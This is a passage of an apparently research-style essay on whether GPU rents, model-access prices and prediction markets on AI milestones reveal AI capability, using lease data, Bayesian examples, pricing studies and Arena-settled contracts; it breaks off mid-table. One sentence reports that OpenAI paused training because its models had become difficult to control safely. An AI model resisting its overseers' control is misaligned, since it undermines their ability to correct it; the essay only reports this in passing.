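Chinese leases provide a rough check, since they involve real chips. SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* quotes 84,000 yuan a month for an H100 server on a five-year lease in October 2026, against 87,000 for one year. If rents start at the one-year rate and fall steadily, those quotes imply a decline of less than 2% a year. For the H200, SMM's *H200 near-spot leased at 127,000, H100 five-year closed listing at 82,000* gives 127,000 yuan for quick delivery and 111,000 for five years, which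 implies a decline of nearly 7% a year by the same method. The leases differ in region, date and terms, and SMM warns against comparing the H200 figures directly. Neither estimate is evidence about rents outside China, where chips are easier to get.

### What one surge is worth

Suppose that someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI capability has recently jumped, perhaps inside a lab that has published nothing. She believes that rents would surge with probability 0.5 if it had, and 0.3 if it hadn't, because shortages cause surges too. These numbers are invented. If rents then surge, Bayes' rule gives

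P(jump | surge) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.15 / 0.36 ≈ 42%

She should raise her estimate of the probability that a jump has happened by 12 percentage points, which still leaves it below 50%. If rents had stayed steady, her estimate would have fallen to about 23%.

A second observation can be more informative if it helps distinguish between the possible causes of a surge in compute prices. Suppose that prices for distant months rise most in 60% of the surges that accompany a jump in AI capabilities, and in only 20% of the others.

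| What she has seen | Chance of a jump |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% |
| A surge | 42% |
| A surge in which distant months rose most | 68% |
| A surge in which they did not | 26% |

The probability in the last row is below her starting point, so a surge of that kind would be evidence against a jump. A second rental index would help much less than the forward curve. If the second index surges 95% of the time when the first one does, whatever the cause, then her probability stays at 42% after she sees it surge.

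Thin trading weakens the evidence further. Suppose she watches a futures price, and whenever there is no genuine surge, a few large orders have a 20% chance of producing a false one. She would then see an apparent surge 60% of the time if capability has jumped and 44% of the time if it hasn't, so seeing one raises her estimate of the probability of a jump only to 37%.

The example depends on the values 0.5 and 0.3, which nobody has measured. Someone who thought surges were equally likely with or without a jump would learn nothing from seeing a surge. The only way to do better than guessing is to look at how rents changed when capability was known to be changing.

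### Cheaper chips, better models

Compute rents fell in 2024 and 2025 while AI capabilities improved. Leodex puts the H100's rent at about $8 an hour in early 2024, when demand for Nvidia's chips far exceeded supply. Amazon reportedly cut its H100 price by 44% in June 2025. By March 2026, SemiAnalysis's H100 spot index was at $2.82 an hour, roughly 65% below Leodex's early 2024 figure. Differences in method between the two sources are unlikely to explain a fall that large.

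During those two years, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, and then GPT-5, and competitors made similar progress. Anyone who used the H100's rental price to gauge capability would have concluded that AI was getting worse. The price most likely fell because supply caught up with demand and newer chips made the H100 less desirable.

The episode shows that compute rents don't always rise and fall with AI capabilities. It doesn't refute Bandi, who says that rents reflect supply as well as demand. His estimate of the value of compute services doesn't rely on rents alone, because it starts from the stock of installed equipment. Customers could easily have spent more in total while paying less per hour.

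### The surge of 2026

Rents were still falling in the first quarter of 2026. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that H100 and B200 rents dropped to about 23% below their January levels. Ornn's B200 index then more than doubled in the six weeks from early March. H100 rents stayed fairly stable until early May, but Semafor reported that month that they had risen by 63% in about four weeks. H200 rents jumped in late May, then fell by around a quarter, and were climbing again by October.

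By then, according to Ornn data in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. The iXBT article gives 143%, 111% and 54% for the same chips. The highest and lowest of these figures match the range Asianet Newsable gives for how far rents were above a depreciation line, so iXBT may have confused the two measures. The 23% drop it reports may also be unreliable.

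There is good evidence that demand had grown. Asianet Newsable reports that token use on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, had climbed sharply since the spring. Higher prices alongside higher use suggest more demand, because a supply shortage alone would not normally raise both. But OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use, and shortages were also pushing prices up. Apollo wrote in June that on-demand GPUs had effectively sold out and that many layers of the supply chain were short at once. SemiAnalysis described customers competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market.

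The purpose of the new demand is less clear. The B200's price rose weeks before the H100's, which fits heavier use of large models better than an increase in cheap training. Over the whole year, though, the H200's price rose more than either. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so its rise could reflect demand for running large models, which need a lot of memory, or the memory shortage itself. The iXBT article notes that the published data don't separate corporate systems from autonomous agents, and don't account for limits on hardware, data centers or power.

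The timing gives little support to the idea that rents anticipate progress. In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, both of which are strong at writing software. Ornn's index of B200 rents was still at $2.31 in early March, so if those models helped cause the surge, rents responded only after their release. We would expect a delay of weeks if customers tried the models, liked them and then needed more chips, in which case rents measure the adoption of models that are already out.

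Kalshi's traders don't seem to have forecast much better. Their curves were fairly flat in the summer, before the H200's rent rose again. One miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, though, and a flat forecast may have been reasonable given what they knew. In October, Nvidia's stock was down 7.6% for the month even though rents were high. Shareholders care about many years of profit, so they could believe that chips were scarce at the time and still doubt that the spending on them would pay off.

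### Training pauses

The published rents are too coarse to test whether prices respond to a pause in training, which should reduce demand for compute on a known date. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks, and in late September it paused training of its most capable models. Between those dates, on 3 September, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which would have increased demand. The rents consist mostly of monthly movements and totals since January, so they don't show whether prices moved before, with or after any of these announcements.

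Daily figures might not have shown much either. Large labs get much of their computing capacity through long contracts, and a company that pauses training still has to pay for its chips and can use them to serve customers. Augment, an investment platform, wrote in July that reserved H100s at the largest cloud companies had stayed around $7.50 an hour while rents at smaller providers swung widely. It also wrote that Reflection AI, which had not yet released a model, had agreed to spend more than $1 billion on chips through 2029. Contracts like that reflect investors' hopes for a lab and lock in demand long before anyone knows how capable its models will be.

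A deeper problem is that rents could fall either because models had become more capable or because they had disappointed. OpenAI paused because its models had become difficult to control safely. If the pause had freed enough chips to lower rents, the fall would have been a sign that capability and risk had increased. But rents would also fall if a lab stopped training because its latest model was disappointing. An outsider would need to know the reason for the pause to interpret the price, and she would learn more from the announcement of the pause than from the price.

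The number of events is also small. Suppose that rents rise in 60% of months regardless of what AI labs do. For five unrelated model releases, there is a 34% chance that rents will rise in the month after at least four of them, and an 8% chance that they will rise after all five. Several releases close together provide even less evidence, because they share the same market conditions. A researcher who can also choose among four chips, several indices and any delay from a day to three months will almost always find a combination in which rents seem to respond to releases.

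## What do the price and rationing of model access reveal?

The price of access to a model should be a better guide to capability than a chip's rent, because customers are paying for what the model does. But a single company usually sets that price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared the prices of 152 models with a composite of their benchmark scores. Models with higher scores cost more, but the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in log price. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 87% cheaper than closed models with the same scores.

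### How companies sell access

Sellers' list prices include one rate for the text a customer sends (input), a higher rate for the text the model writes (output), and a much lower rate for input that the system has recently processed and stored (cached input). Sellers also set quotas per minute or per day, known as rate limits. Large customers can reserve capacity or negotiate their own terms.

Because of these private terms, list prices don't always match what customers pay. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds an index of model prices from 21,024 posted prices and warns that the public record doesn't show discounts. If discounts grew over the period, the prices customers paid fell faster than the index.

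The routing service OpenRouter resells access to models and charges a fee of about 5%. Cloud companies also resell closed models, nearly always at the creator's own price.

Closed models' list prices rarely change. Demirer and colleagues found a change in only 1.8% of weekly observations. New versions often start at the old version's price, as Claude 4 Sonnet did when it followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the price alone doesn't show the improvement. Zhu finds the same across the market. From January 2025 to July 2026, the average posted price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year, while their average measured capability rose by about 1.5 standard deviations.

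A low price may mean that a model is cheap to run, or that the seller is giving up profit to win customers. The Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* favors the second explanation, interpreting simple per-token pricing as a sign that companies are putting adoption ahead of short-term profit. Without knowing the seller's costs, an outsider can't tell how much of a price cut comes from lower costs and how much from lower profit.

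### One model, many hosts

Prices for open-weight models are a better guide to costs, because many companies can host the same model and compete for customers. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares competing hosts of six such models using identical test questions. For one small Llama model, the most expensive host charged 8.8 times as much as the cheapest.

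Every host starts from the same weights, so a gap like that can't come from the model's underlying capability. It partly reflects speed. In all 21 of the larger comparisons that He and colleagues ran, hosts that charged more tended to respond faster. Price had almost no relationship with accuracy (a median rank correlation of 0.05) or with availability.

The hosts did differ in accuracy, though. On multi-step math, hosts of one larger Llama model scored between 40% and 75%. In five of 18 smaller comparisons, the cheapest host scored more than five percentage points below the best one. Hosts can change a model's behavior by, for example, storing its weights at lower precision to save money.

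Competition still makes these prices useful for measuring technical progress. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, reason that hosts of open-weight models can't charge much more than their computing costs. They take the yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with these models and remove the part due to cheaper hardware. They attribute the remaining threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. Closed models' list prices would have given a less clean estimate.

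One weakness of this estimate is that Gundlach and colleagues use the lowest price on offer but take the benchmark scores from a separate database. If the cheapest host serves a degraded version of the model, the estimate may match that host's price with a score its version can't achieve.

### What routing data show

OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes, so its data show which models customers choose as well as what sellers charge. Demirer and colleagues found that the most-used models changed quickly. The top ten in December 2025 handled about 60% of that month's tokens, and none had existed in February. Programmers moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, 4 and 4.5 soon after each release, which suggests they noticed improvements.

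For other work, customers often don't want the most capable model. In December 2025, the best available model scored above 0.7 on the capability index that Demirer and colleagues used, but 90% of tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less. A model's share of tokens can therefore rise because it is cheap or fast. The share of open-weight models rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and fell back to 25% in December, although their capability didn't fall in the autumn.

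A model's share of tokens can also differ greatly from its share of spending. In *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens sent through OpenRouter, Claude Sonnet 4 processed somewhat more tokens than Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at about 13 times the price. Customers must therefore have spent at least 15 times as much on Claude Sonnet 4. Spending is the better measure of which model people value enough to pay for.

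Two estimates of how customers respond to price differ widely, but they measure different things. In *State of AI*, a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, while Demirer and colleagues estimate an increase of slightly more than 10%. The first estimate compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better, which hides some of the effect of price. The second compares hosts of the same model from day to day, so it mostly shows how readily customers switch hosts. Neither shows how much total use would grow if every model became cheaper.

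OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Many are startups, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent use. But the data occasionally include models that haven't been announced yet. OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter under the name Optimus Alpha before announcing it, so people could try the model and track its use without knowing who made it.

### The price of a token and the price of a task

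Even a perfect record of token prices would be misleading, because models need different numbers of tokens for the same work. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two OpenAI models that reached about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about five million and cost roughly a third as much in total. Token use fell by a factor of nearly nine and cost by a factor of only three, so the price per output token must have almost tripled. A token price index would have risen steeply even though the same result had become much cheaper.

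AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, make token prices even harder to interpret. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents use about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical multi-round chat, and that token use varies widely even between runs. In the coding runs that *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) analyzed, cached input made up about 90% of tokens but 27% of the cost, while output made up under 4% of tokens and 54% of the cost. Zhu's index assumes three input tokens for every output token and no caching. At those runs' prices, that mix would cost about six times as much per token as the agents' actual mix.

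The available measures give very different pictures of how fast prices are changing:

| What the researchers measured | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Posted price of the same model (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | Falls 7% |
| Posted price per token at constant capability (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | Falls 40% |
| Cost of a given benchmark score (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024 to November 2025 | Falls by a factor of 5 to 10 |
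| Cost of running the leading models on a benchmark (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024 to November 2025 | Rises by a factor of 3 to 18 |
| Cost of a completed task at constant capability (Zhu) | Three series ending in July 2026 | Could be rising or falling |

The two results from Gundlach and colleagues are compatible, because matching last year's performance gets cheaper while the newest models use so much computing power that the best performance gets more expensive. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, scores improved only about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of running the test constant. Here prices do help interpret capability, because they show how much of an improvement came with higher spending.

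The gap between the 40% fall and the five- to tenfold fall is harder to explain. Gundlach and colleagues follow the models that offer the best value on a particular test, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. But when Zhu follows only the cheapest models above a capability threshold, the price per token still falls by only 37% to 57% a year. The choice of threshold probably matters, because Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores and only 1.7-fold (about 41%) for the lowest. The periods also differ, and Zhu's index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

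Zhu tried to measure the cost of completed tasks, but the data can't confirm or refute the estimate by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's token counts cover only 14 of the 87 models in their study. The counts also come from a single round of measurements in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. Zhu withdrew the paper's original result in the November 2026 revision.

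Any price "at constant capability" also depends on how the researcher measures capability. Zhu suspected that the models' training data included questions from six of the benchmarks. Removing those six barely changed the models' ranking, but under one method it reduced the estimated price decline from 59% a year to 32%. These indices use benchmark scores as an input, so they can't be independent evidence of how capable models are.

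### When access is not for sale

In September 2026, OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber functions of its GPT-6 Astra model for a small group of users, so those functions had no open-market price. A public price index has to omit such functions, which can distort it. Suppose a company sells three services at $5, $10 and $45 per million tokens, then limits the third to a few vetted customers. The average public price falls from $20 to $7.50, although no service has become cheaper and the company can do everything it could before.

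Companies have the most reason to withhold a function when it is powerful enough to do damage, so public prices reveal the least about the capabilities that matter most for risk. Routing data have the same gap, because routers can't record requests that users aren't allowed to send.

A restriction can itself be evidence, but only if outsiders can work out the reason for it. The most ordinary reason is a shortage. Suppose a host can process 100 million tokens an hour and charges $1 per million, and customers ask for 150 million. At that price, it has to refuse a third of the requests. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of how customers respond to one host's price implies that charging a little under $1.50 would remove the excess demand. If the list price stays at $1, outsiders can't learn of the shortage from it.

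Access seems to change more often than price. He and colleagues repeated their measurements twice over 43 days and found that posted prices rarely moved. But the cheapest host that was both accurate and available changed in four of 17 comparisons in the first 13 days, and in two of 18 over the next 30. The causes included rate limits, hosts leaving the market and others becoming available again. Since the models stayed the same, these changes reflect the hosts' capacity and reliability.

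Whether customers can pay to avoid a restriction helps show why the seller imposed it. If a larger payment buys a higher quota, the seller is probably short of chips or charging more to customers who value access more. If no payment will unlock a particular function but the rest of the model is still for sale, caution is the more likely reason. The restriction on Astra fits the second pattern, because a general chip shortage would give OpenAI little reason to restrict cyber functions in particular.

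When a company restricts a function of its model out of caution, that is some evidence of capability, since a company that gives up sales presumably believes the function works well enough to be dangerous. But the restriction doesn't show how well the function works, and companies have other reasons to restrict access. They may fear legal liability or want to stop competitors from distilling the model (training a smaller one to imitate its answers). Being known for a model too dangerous to sell could also be good publicity. Outsiders would learn far more from independent tests of the function than from the restriction.

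### Would token futures help?

*AI Token Futures Market* proposes futures on model access. The unit is the Standard Inference Token, one token from a model that performs at least as well as GPT-4 Turbo did in January 2024 on three benchmarks. Each contract would cover a million of these tokens and settle on a volume-weighted average of providers' prices, with each provider's weight capped at 30%.

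To compare models of different quality, the index multiplies each model's price by the standard model's score and divides by the model's own score. This adjustment is far too small. Suppose basic models match the standard score of 86 and cost $2 per million tokens, and better models score 93 and cost $10. The adjustment lowers the $10 price only to $9.25. If the better models' share of use then grows from 30% to 40%, the index rises from $4.17 to $4.90 even though no prices have changed. A trader who predicted that rise would have forecast the adoption of better models rather than the cost of a standard token.

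The proposal's main evidence is a simulation of 10,000 possible price paths over three years. The proposal reports that futures would reduce the volatility of companies' computing costs by 62% to 78%, but its own results for three scenarios imply a reduction of 53% to 70%. In those scenarios, hedging removes 78% to 91% of the variance, and volatility is the square root of variance.

A larger problem is that the simulation assumes the price risk that the futures are meant to hedge. Its token prices fluctuate continually and jump about three times a year, but closed models' list prices usually stay fixed for months. *AI Token Futures Market* says that token prices have mostly fallen steadily, but predicts larger swings once demand outgrows supply. Until then, companies have more reason to worry about how many tokens their agents will use, and a contract on the price per token can't protect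 them from that.

The market could also be very thin. The proposal would require market makers to offer at least 50 contracts at a time, worth about $100 at the simulation's starting price of about $2 each. A company would need about 500,000 contracts to cover a monthly bill of $1 million. An exchange could easily fix this by making the contracts larger, but it would still have to find people willing to trade against the companies that set the prices. As with GPU rental futures, a provider could profit by selling contracts and then cutting its own list price. The proposal includes position limits and disclosure rules to deal with such conflicts.

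If enough outsiders did trade token futures, the prices could combine what those traders know about hardware costs, competition and how long sellers will keep subsidizing customers. That would help businesses plan their budgets. The prices would reveal little about frontier models, because the contract's standard is a model from January 2024, and they would reveal nothing about functions that companies refuse to sell.

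## How informative are prediction markets on AI milestones?

Traders set the prices of contracts on AI milestones, such as which model will top a ranking or when the next one will come out, whereas sellers set the price of access to a model. Milestone contracts therefore seem to offer a more direct view of AI progress than chip rents or token prices do. Their prices move within hours of news, and they sometimes correctly reflect things that companies haven't announced. But most of these contracts pay out based on a company's announcement or a model's rank on one website, which limits what even a perfect price could show about capability.

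### What traders can bet on

Betting on AI releases began before the recent boom in prediction markets. The CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2023) lists a Kalshi contract from April 2023 on the release date of GPT-5, which OpenAI released more than two years later.

The busiest contracts now ask who will have the best AI model at the end of the month. Polymarket's version pays on a company and Kalshi's on a named model, but both use the rankings of Arena, a website where users compare models' answers and vote for the better one. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) tracks both contracts using the exchanges' own data feeds. These are six of its 15 months:

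| Month | Polymarket winner | Polymarket volume | Kalshi winner | Kalshi volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Google | $4.7 million | gemini-2.5-pro | $279,000 |
| December 2025 | Google | $36.3 million | gemini-3-pro | $471,000 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $22.5 million | claude-opus-4-6 | $3.2 million |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | $22.3 million | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | $56,000 |
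| July 2026 | Anthropic | $8.2 million | None of the listed models | $1.7 million |
| October 2026 | Google | $4.2 million | None of the listed models | $97,000 |

Polymarket's contract isn't thin by volume, although its volume fell by 88% between December 2025 and October 2026. But a high total can include very little trading in the outcomes that matter. Polymarket's *Which company has top AI model end of June?* had $1.45 million of volume when Anthropic was the favorite at 67%. Only $29,349 of that was in the Anthropic contract, so the total overstates how much trading was behind the 67%. The contract on Z.ai, a Chinese company with a 1% chance, had $412,801. Traders may like cheap long shots, or the site may count contracts at face value, in which case buyers paid only about $4,000 for the Z.ai contracts at one cent each.

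Narrower contracts are much thinner. Struct's *Will claude-opus-4-7-thinking have the best AI model on May 8, 2026?* counted 47 traders and 95 trades worth a total of $2,239. Other contracts pay if any model reaches a given Arena score by the end of 2026. In April, one Arena-score contract had an 11-cent spread and about $214 of volume. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* later showed $95,000 of volume across five thresholds, but only $38 in the previous 24 hours. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score of at least* lists someone with fewer than three contracts among the top traders for the 1650 threshold.

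The prices in this family also look unreliable. Traders gave a 13% chance that a model would reach 1600 and an 8.5% chance that one would reach 1700. These prices imply that if a model reached 1600, there was a 65% chance that one would reach 1700 by the same deadline. On 24 November, the top score was still 1539. Someone who thought 1700 was nearly impossible could have bet against it, but would have had to tie up 91.5 cents until the end of the year to earn 8.5 cents.

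Few contracts pay out based on scores from tests with right and wrong answers. Polymarket's *OpenAI GPT score on FrontierMath Benchmark by June 30?* gave a 66% chance of a score of at least 60% on the mathematics test and a 25% chance of at least 70%, with a trading volume of $34,665. Kalshi has also written terms for a contract on which coding model is best, to be settled using LiveBench, another set of tests.

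Manifold, a play-money site, covers a wider range of AI questions because its users can create their own. Asterisk (2026) notes that this is possible only there. Manifold's markets are usually small, averaging 27 traders in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment.

A contract on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, has to specify what event triggers a payout. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* showed prices for a Kalshi contract that pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI. The prices were 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% for one before 2028 and 44% for one before 2030. A company can make that announcement early for publicity or avoid it for years, so the 44% is a forecast of whether OpenAI will say it has attained AGI, which may differ from whether it has.

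### How a "best model" contract pays

On 24 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking with 1,539 points, followed by two other Google models, Argon at 1,528 and Neon at 1,523. Kalshi had a contract on whether Carbon would lead on 31 December.

Arena scores work much like chess ratings. If one model is d points ahead of another, the expected share of votes for it in a direct comparison, ignoring ties, is

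1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Carbon's 11-point lead over Argon implies an expected win rate of 51.6% in head-to-head comparisons. Few users would notice this difference, but it decides whether a Kalshi contract pays one dollar or nothing. Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification Regarding the Initial Listing* (2024) describes a contract on the "difference in capability" between OpenAI's and Google's best models, which also pays out based on the gap between their Arena scores.

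The rules vary between exchanges and even between contracts on the same exchange. The table compares the December contracts that DeFi Rate describes with a daily one from Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?*:

| | Kalshi, 31 December | Polymarket, 31 December | Polymarket, 17 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays on | A named model | A company | A named model |
| Checks Arena at (New York time) | 10 a.m. | Noon | Noon |
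| Ranks models by | Rank (UB) | Rank | Score |
| Breaks ties by | Score, then votes, then earlier release | Unrounded score, then company name | Model name |

All three contracts use the ranking with style control off. Style control is a statistical adjustment that tries to remove the advantage a model gets from longer or more heavily formatted answers. Arena turns it on by default, so the ranking visitors see first is not the one used to settle these contracts. Polymarket also lists a version with style control on. If a company trained its model to write longer answers with more headings, the model could move from second to first in the ranking without style control and stay second in the ranking with it, even though it had become no more capable.

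Ties are common under Rank (UB), because Arena treats two models as tied when the margins of error around their scores overlap. Ties matter little under Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, the terms for the named-model contract, because the higher score breaks them. But under *TOPAI*, Kalshi's terms for a contract on companies, a company's contract doesn't pay if its top model is tied with another model. Suppose each score has a margin of six points. Carbon's range is then 1,533 to 1,545 and Argon's is 1,522 to 1,534, so they tie for first. Under a literal reading of the terms, Google's contract doesn't pay, even though Google made both models. If more people vote and the margins shrink to five points, the ranges no longer overlap and the contract pays.

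Some contracts break ties alphabetically. Under the April rules, if Claude Opus 4.6 had tied with its "thinking" version, which reasons at length before it answers, the ordinary version would have won because its name comes first. Shares in the thinking version, which were trading at 95.4 cents, would have become worthless. On the January contract in Accrue's *Which company has the top AI model end of January?*, Google would have won a tie with xAI for the same reason.

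Unreleased models cause bigger problems. Struct's May contract counted any model not on its list as "Other", so a better model released the day before the deadline would have made "Other" the winner. In July, September and October 2026, every model Kalshi listed lost. Someone who correctly expected Google to lead in October could have won on Polymarket, but not by buying any of Kalshi's three listed models. For the same reason, adding up Kalshi's prices for several Claude models doesn't give Anthropic's chance of winning.

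Timing can also change who wins. If a new model takes the lead at 11 a.m. on 31 December, Kalshi will pay on the old leader and Polymarket on the new one. Kalshi also ignores corrections Arena makes after the contract expires.

Google's November price of 97.25% on Polymarket was therefore a forecast of one ranking at noon on one day, rather than a measure of which company had the most capable AI. It was probably a good forecast, since Google already had the top three models with six days left.

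### When the source changes or the exchanges disagree

A contract's outcome also depends on whoever maintains the page used to settle it. Astral Codex Ten's forecasting column, *Mantic Monday*, describes a Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture a Ukrainian town. Polymarket used a respected research institute's maps to settle it. A few hours before the deadline, someone changed the map to show the town as captured, and Polymarket paid out on yes. The institute then said the change was unapproved and dismissed a staff member. No similar case involving Arena is known, but Arena's scores come from users' votes, so a trader could try to influence a close race by voting for one side.

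Benchmarks can change for legitimate reasons, such as correcting errors. Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) that it had corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems. It published the corrected set on 12 June, before Polymarket's contract on OpenAI's FrontierMath score ended on 30 June. The corrections could raise or lower a model's score without any change to the model, so traders had to predict Epoch's decisions as well as OpenAI's progress.

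Exchanges can also interpret the same event differently. Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* describes bets on who would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show. The rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics but didn't audibly sing. Polymarket decided that she had performed, while Kalshi read its terms more conservatively. In AI markets, words such as "release" and "AGI" leave at least as much room for disagreement as "perform" did.

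### Betting on GPT-6

Release contracts are among the most heavily traded milestone contracts, and an example from September 2026 shows both how quickly their prices respond and how hard those prices are to interpret. OpenAI had said that it would soon release a model called Astra, but not whether the model would be called GPT-6. *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) recorded Kalshi's order books on the afternoon of 2 September. The contract on Astra's release before October was trading at 98 to 99 cents. The contract on the release of "GPT-6 or greater" before October was trading at 87 to 89 cents, a spread of only two cents, and had an open interest of 77,819 contracts.

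Almost any release that paid the GPT-6 contract would also pay the Astra contract, so dividing one price by the other gives the probability that Astra would be called GPT-6 if OpenAI released it in time:

88 / 98.5 ≈ 89%

On the same day, Hari's site gave six AI models the contract rules and the public record, but no market prices. Their median probability for the name was 39%. Their answers cited OpenAI's posts, which had only called the upcoming model Astra. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra.

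The market was right that afternoon but had been badly wrong that morning. The GPT-6 contract traded as low as 17 cents around 11 a.m. and above 80 by 12:30 p.m., and Hari found no OpenAI statement that explained the change. Somebody may have known the name, traders may have picked up on a hint that Hari missed, or a few large buyers may have guessed correctly. An outsider looking at the price at 11 a.m. could not have told that it was too low, even though more than 200,000 contracts were traded over that contract's life.

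The Astra contract's price moved more sensibly. Bids on a release before 18 September rose from 73 cents on Monday night to 93 on Wednesday morning, after OpenAI published a post about its preparations for release. The price reflected the post's implications for timing within hours and was free for anyone to see, which is what people hope for from a prediction market. But the same post said that Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability. That was much more important for judging risk, and neither contract's payout depended on it.

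The outcome of a contract on a model's release can also depend on whether access for a few chosen customers counts as a public release. Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE* excludes a closed beta (a private test) but counts a release to only some paying members. On 2 September, Polymarket traders gave an 85.5% chance that OpenAI would release Astra by 3 September. On 3 September, OpenAI said in its launch post that Astra would go first to a limited set of organizations, and to paying ChatGPT customers over the following days.

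### What insiders know

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. The Information reported that a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet in the previous week that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December, and that four of them together made over $13,000. The bets looked suspicious but didn't prove that the account holders worked at OpenAI.

In February 2026, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name or trades, according to the *Wired* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. *Wired* also described an analysis by the data firm Unusual Whales, which found 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI-related events across 60 accounts, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). In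 one case, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI announced its web browser.

A winning streak can be weak evidence of inside knowledge. Astral Codex Ten describes a trader called AlphaRaccoon, who got 22 of 23 questions right about Google's most popular searches and made $1 million. Someone guessing at random on yes/no questions with even odds would get at least 22 right about once in 350,000 tries. But if each question had an obvious answer that was 90% likely to be right, a person with no inside knowledge would do that well 32% of the time. The size of the profit is better evidence than the number of correct answers, because a trader can't make much money by betting on outcomes that everyone already expects.

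The column also notes that Polymarket settles about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi nearly five thousand. If each market had one outcome with a 1% chance, about 60 of those outcomes would happen every month, and the people who bet on them would look like insiders. Journalists have little reason to write about the accounts that lost.

Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading should only make prices more accurate, which is bad for other traders but good for people who want information. This is right in the short run. If someone who knows a model's launch date buys yes contracts until the price rises from 40 cents to 80, the new price is a better forecast. But outsiders who expect to keep losing to insiders will stop trading, which leaves fewer people to trade on public evidence when no insider trades.

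Insiders' bets are also less useful than they sound. The bets on the browser came hours before the announcement, so anyone following the price would have learned the news only slightly early. Release dates are easy to trade on because there are contracts for them, the outcome is clear, and many employees know them. A researcher who discovers that an unreleased model can do something dangerous usually has no contract that covers it. She could bet on a delay, but the price would not show why traders expected a later release.

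Companies and exchanges have become stricter. OpenAI's policy forbids employees to use its confidential information for personal gain on prediction markets, and The Information reported that more companies were making sure their stock-trading rules also covered these sites. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes Kalshi and Polymarket as having courted insiders because their bets provide a "signal", but by June 2026 ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* described a race among prediction markets to curb insider trading.

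The clearest enforcement case, which did not involve AI, concerned a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast. *MrBeast fired video editor after the predictions market Kalshi accused the employee* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Kalshi found the editor had traded about $4,000 with "near-perfect" success. The editor was fired and, according to Tech Times, fined more than $20,000. In October, Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026) reported that Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets on a White House appointment. Small trades can therefore attract attention, at least on an exchange that knows its customers' names. On Polymarket's blockchain, anyone can trace trades to an account, but tracing the account to a person is much harder.

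### No accuracy score for AI contracts

None of the large studies of prediction markets reports a separate Brier score for AI milestone contracts. The closest is a study in Asterisk, which collected about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, selected 6,797 that could be useful to people other than gamblers, and measured the accuracy of the settled ones 7, 30 and 90 days before they ended. Its results combine AI with other subjects. Higher volume was associated with better accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, which made up about a quarter of the sample. Most "best model" contracts are much shorter.

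DeFi Rate's record gives the winners of 15 monthly contracts, from August 2025 to October 2026, but no prices from before they settled, so we can't use it to calculate the market's Brier score. We can calculate how well a very simple forecast would have done, as a baseline for judging the market.

The simple forecast is that the company that won an earlier month will win again. On Polymarket, the winner was the same as a month earlier in 12 of 14 cases, and the same as three months earlier in 8 of 12. A forecaster who always gave those percentages would have had the following scores:

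| How far ahead | Same company won | Brier score of the simple forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 12 of 14 (86%) | 0.12 |
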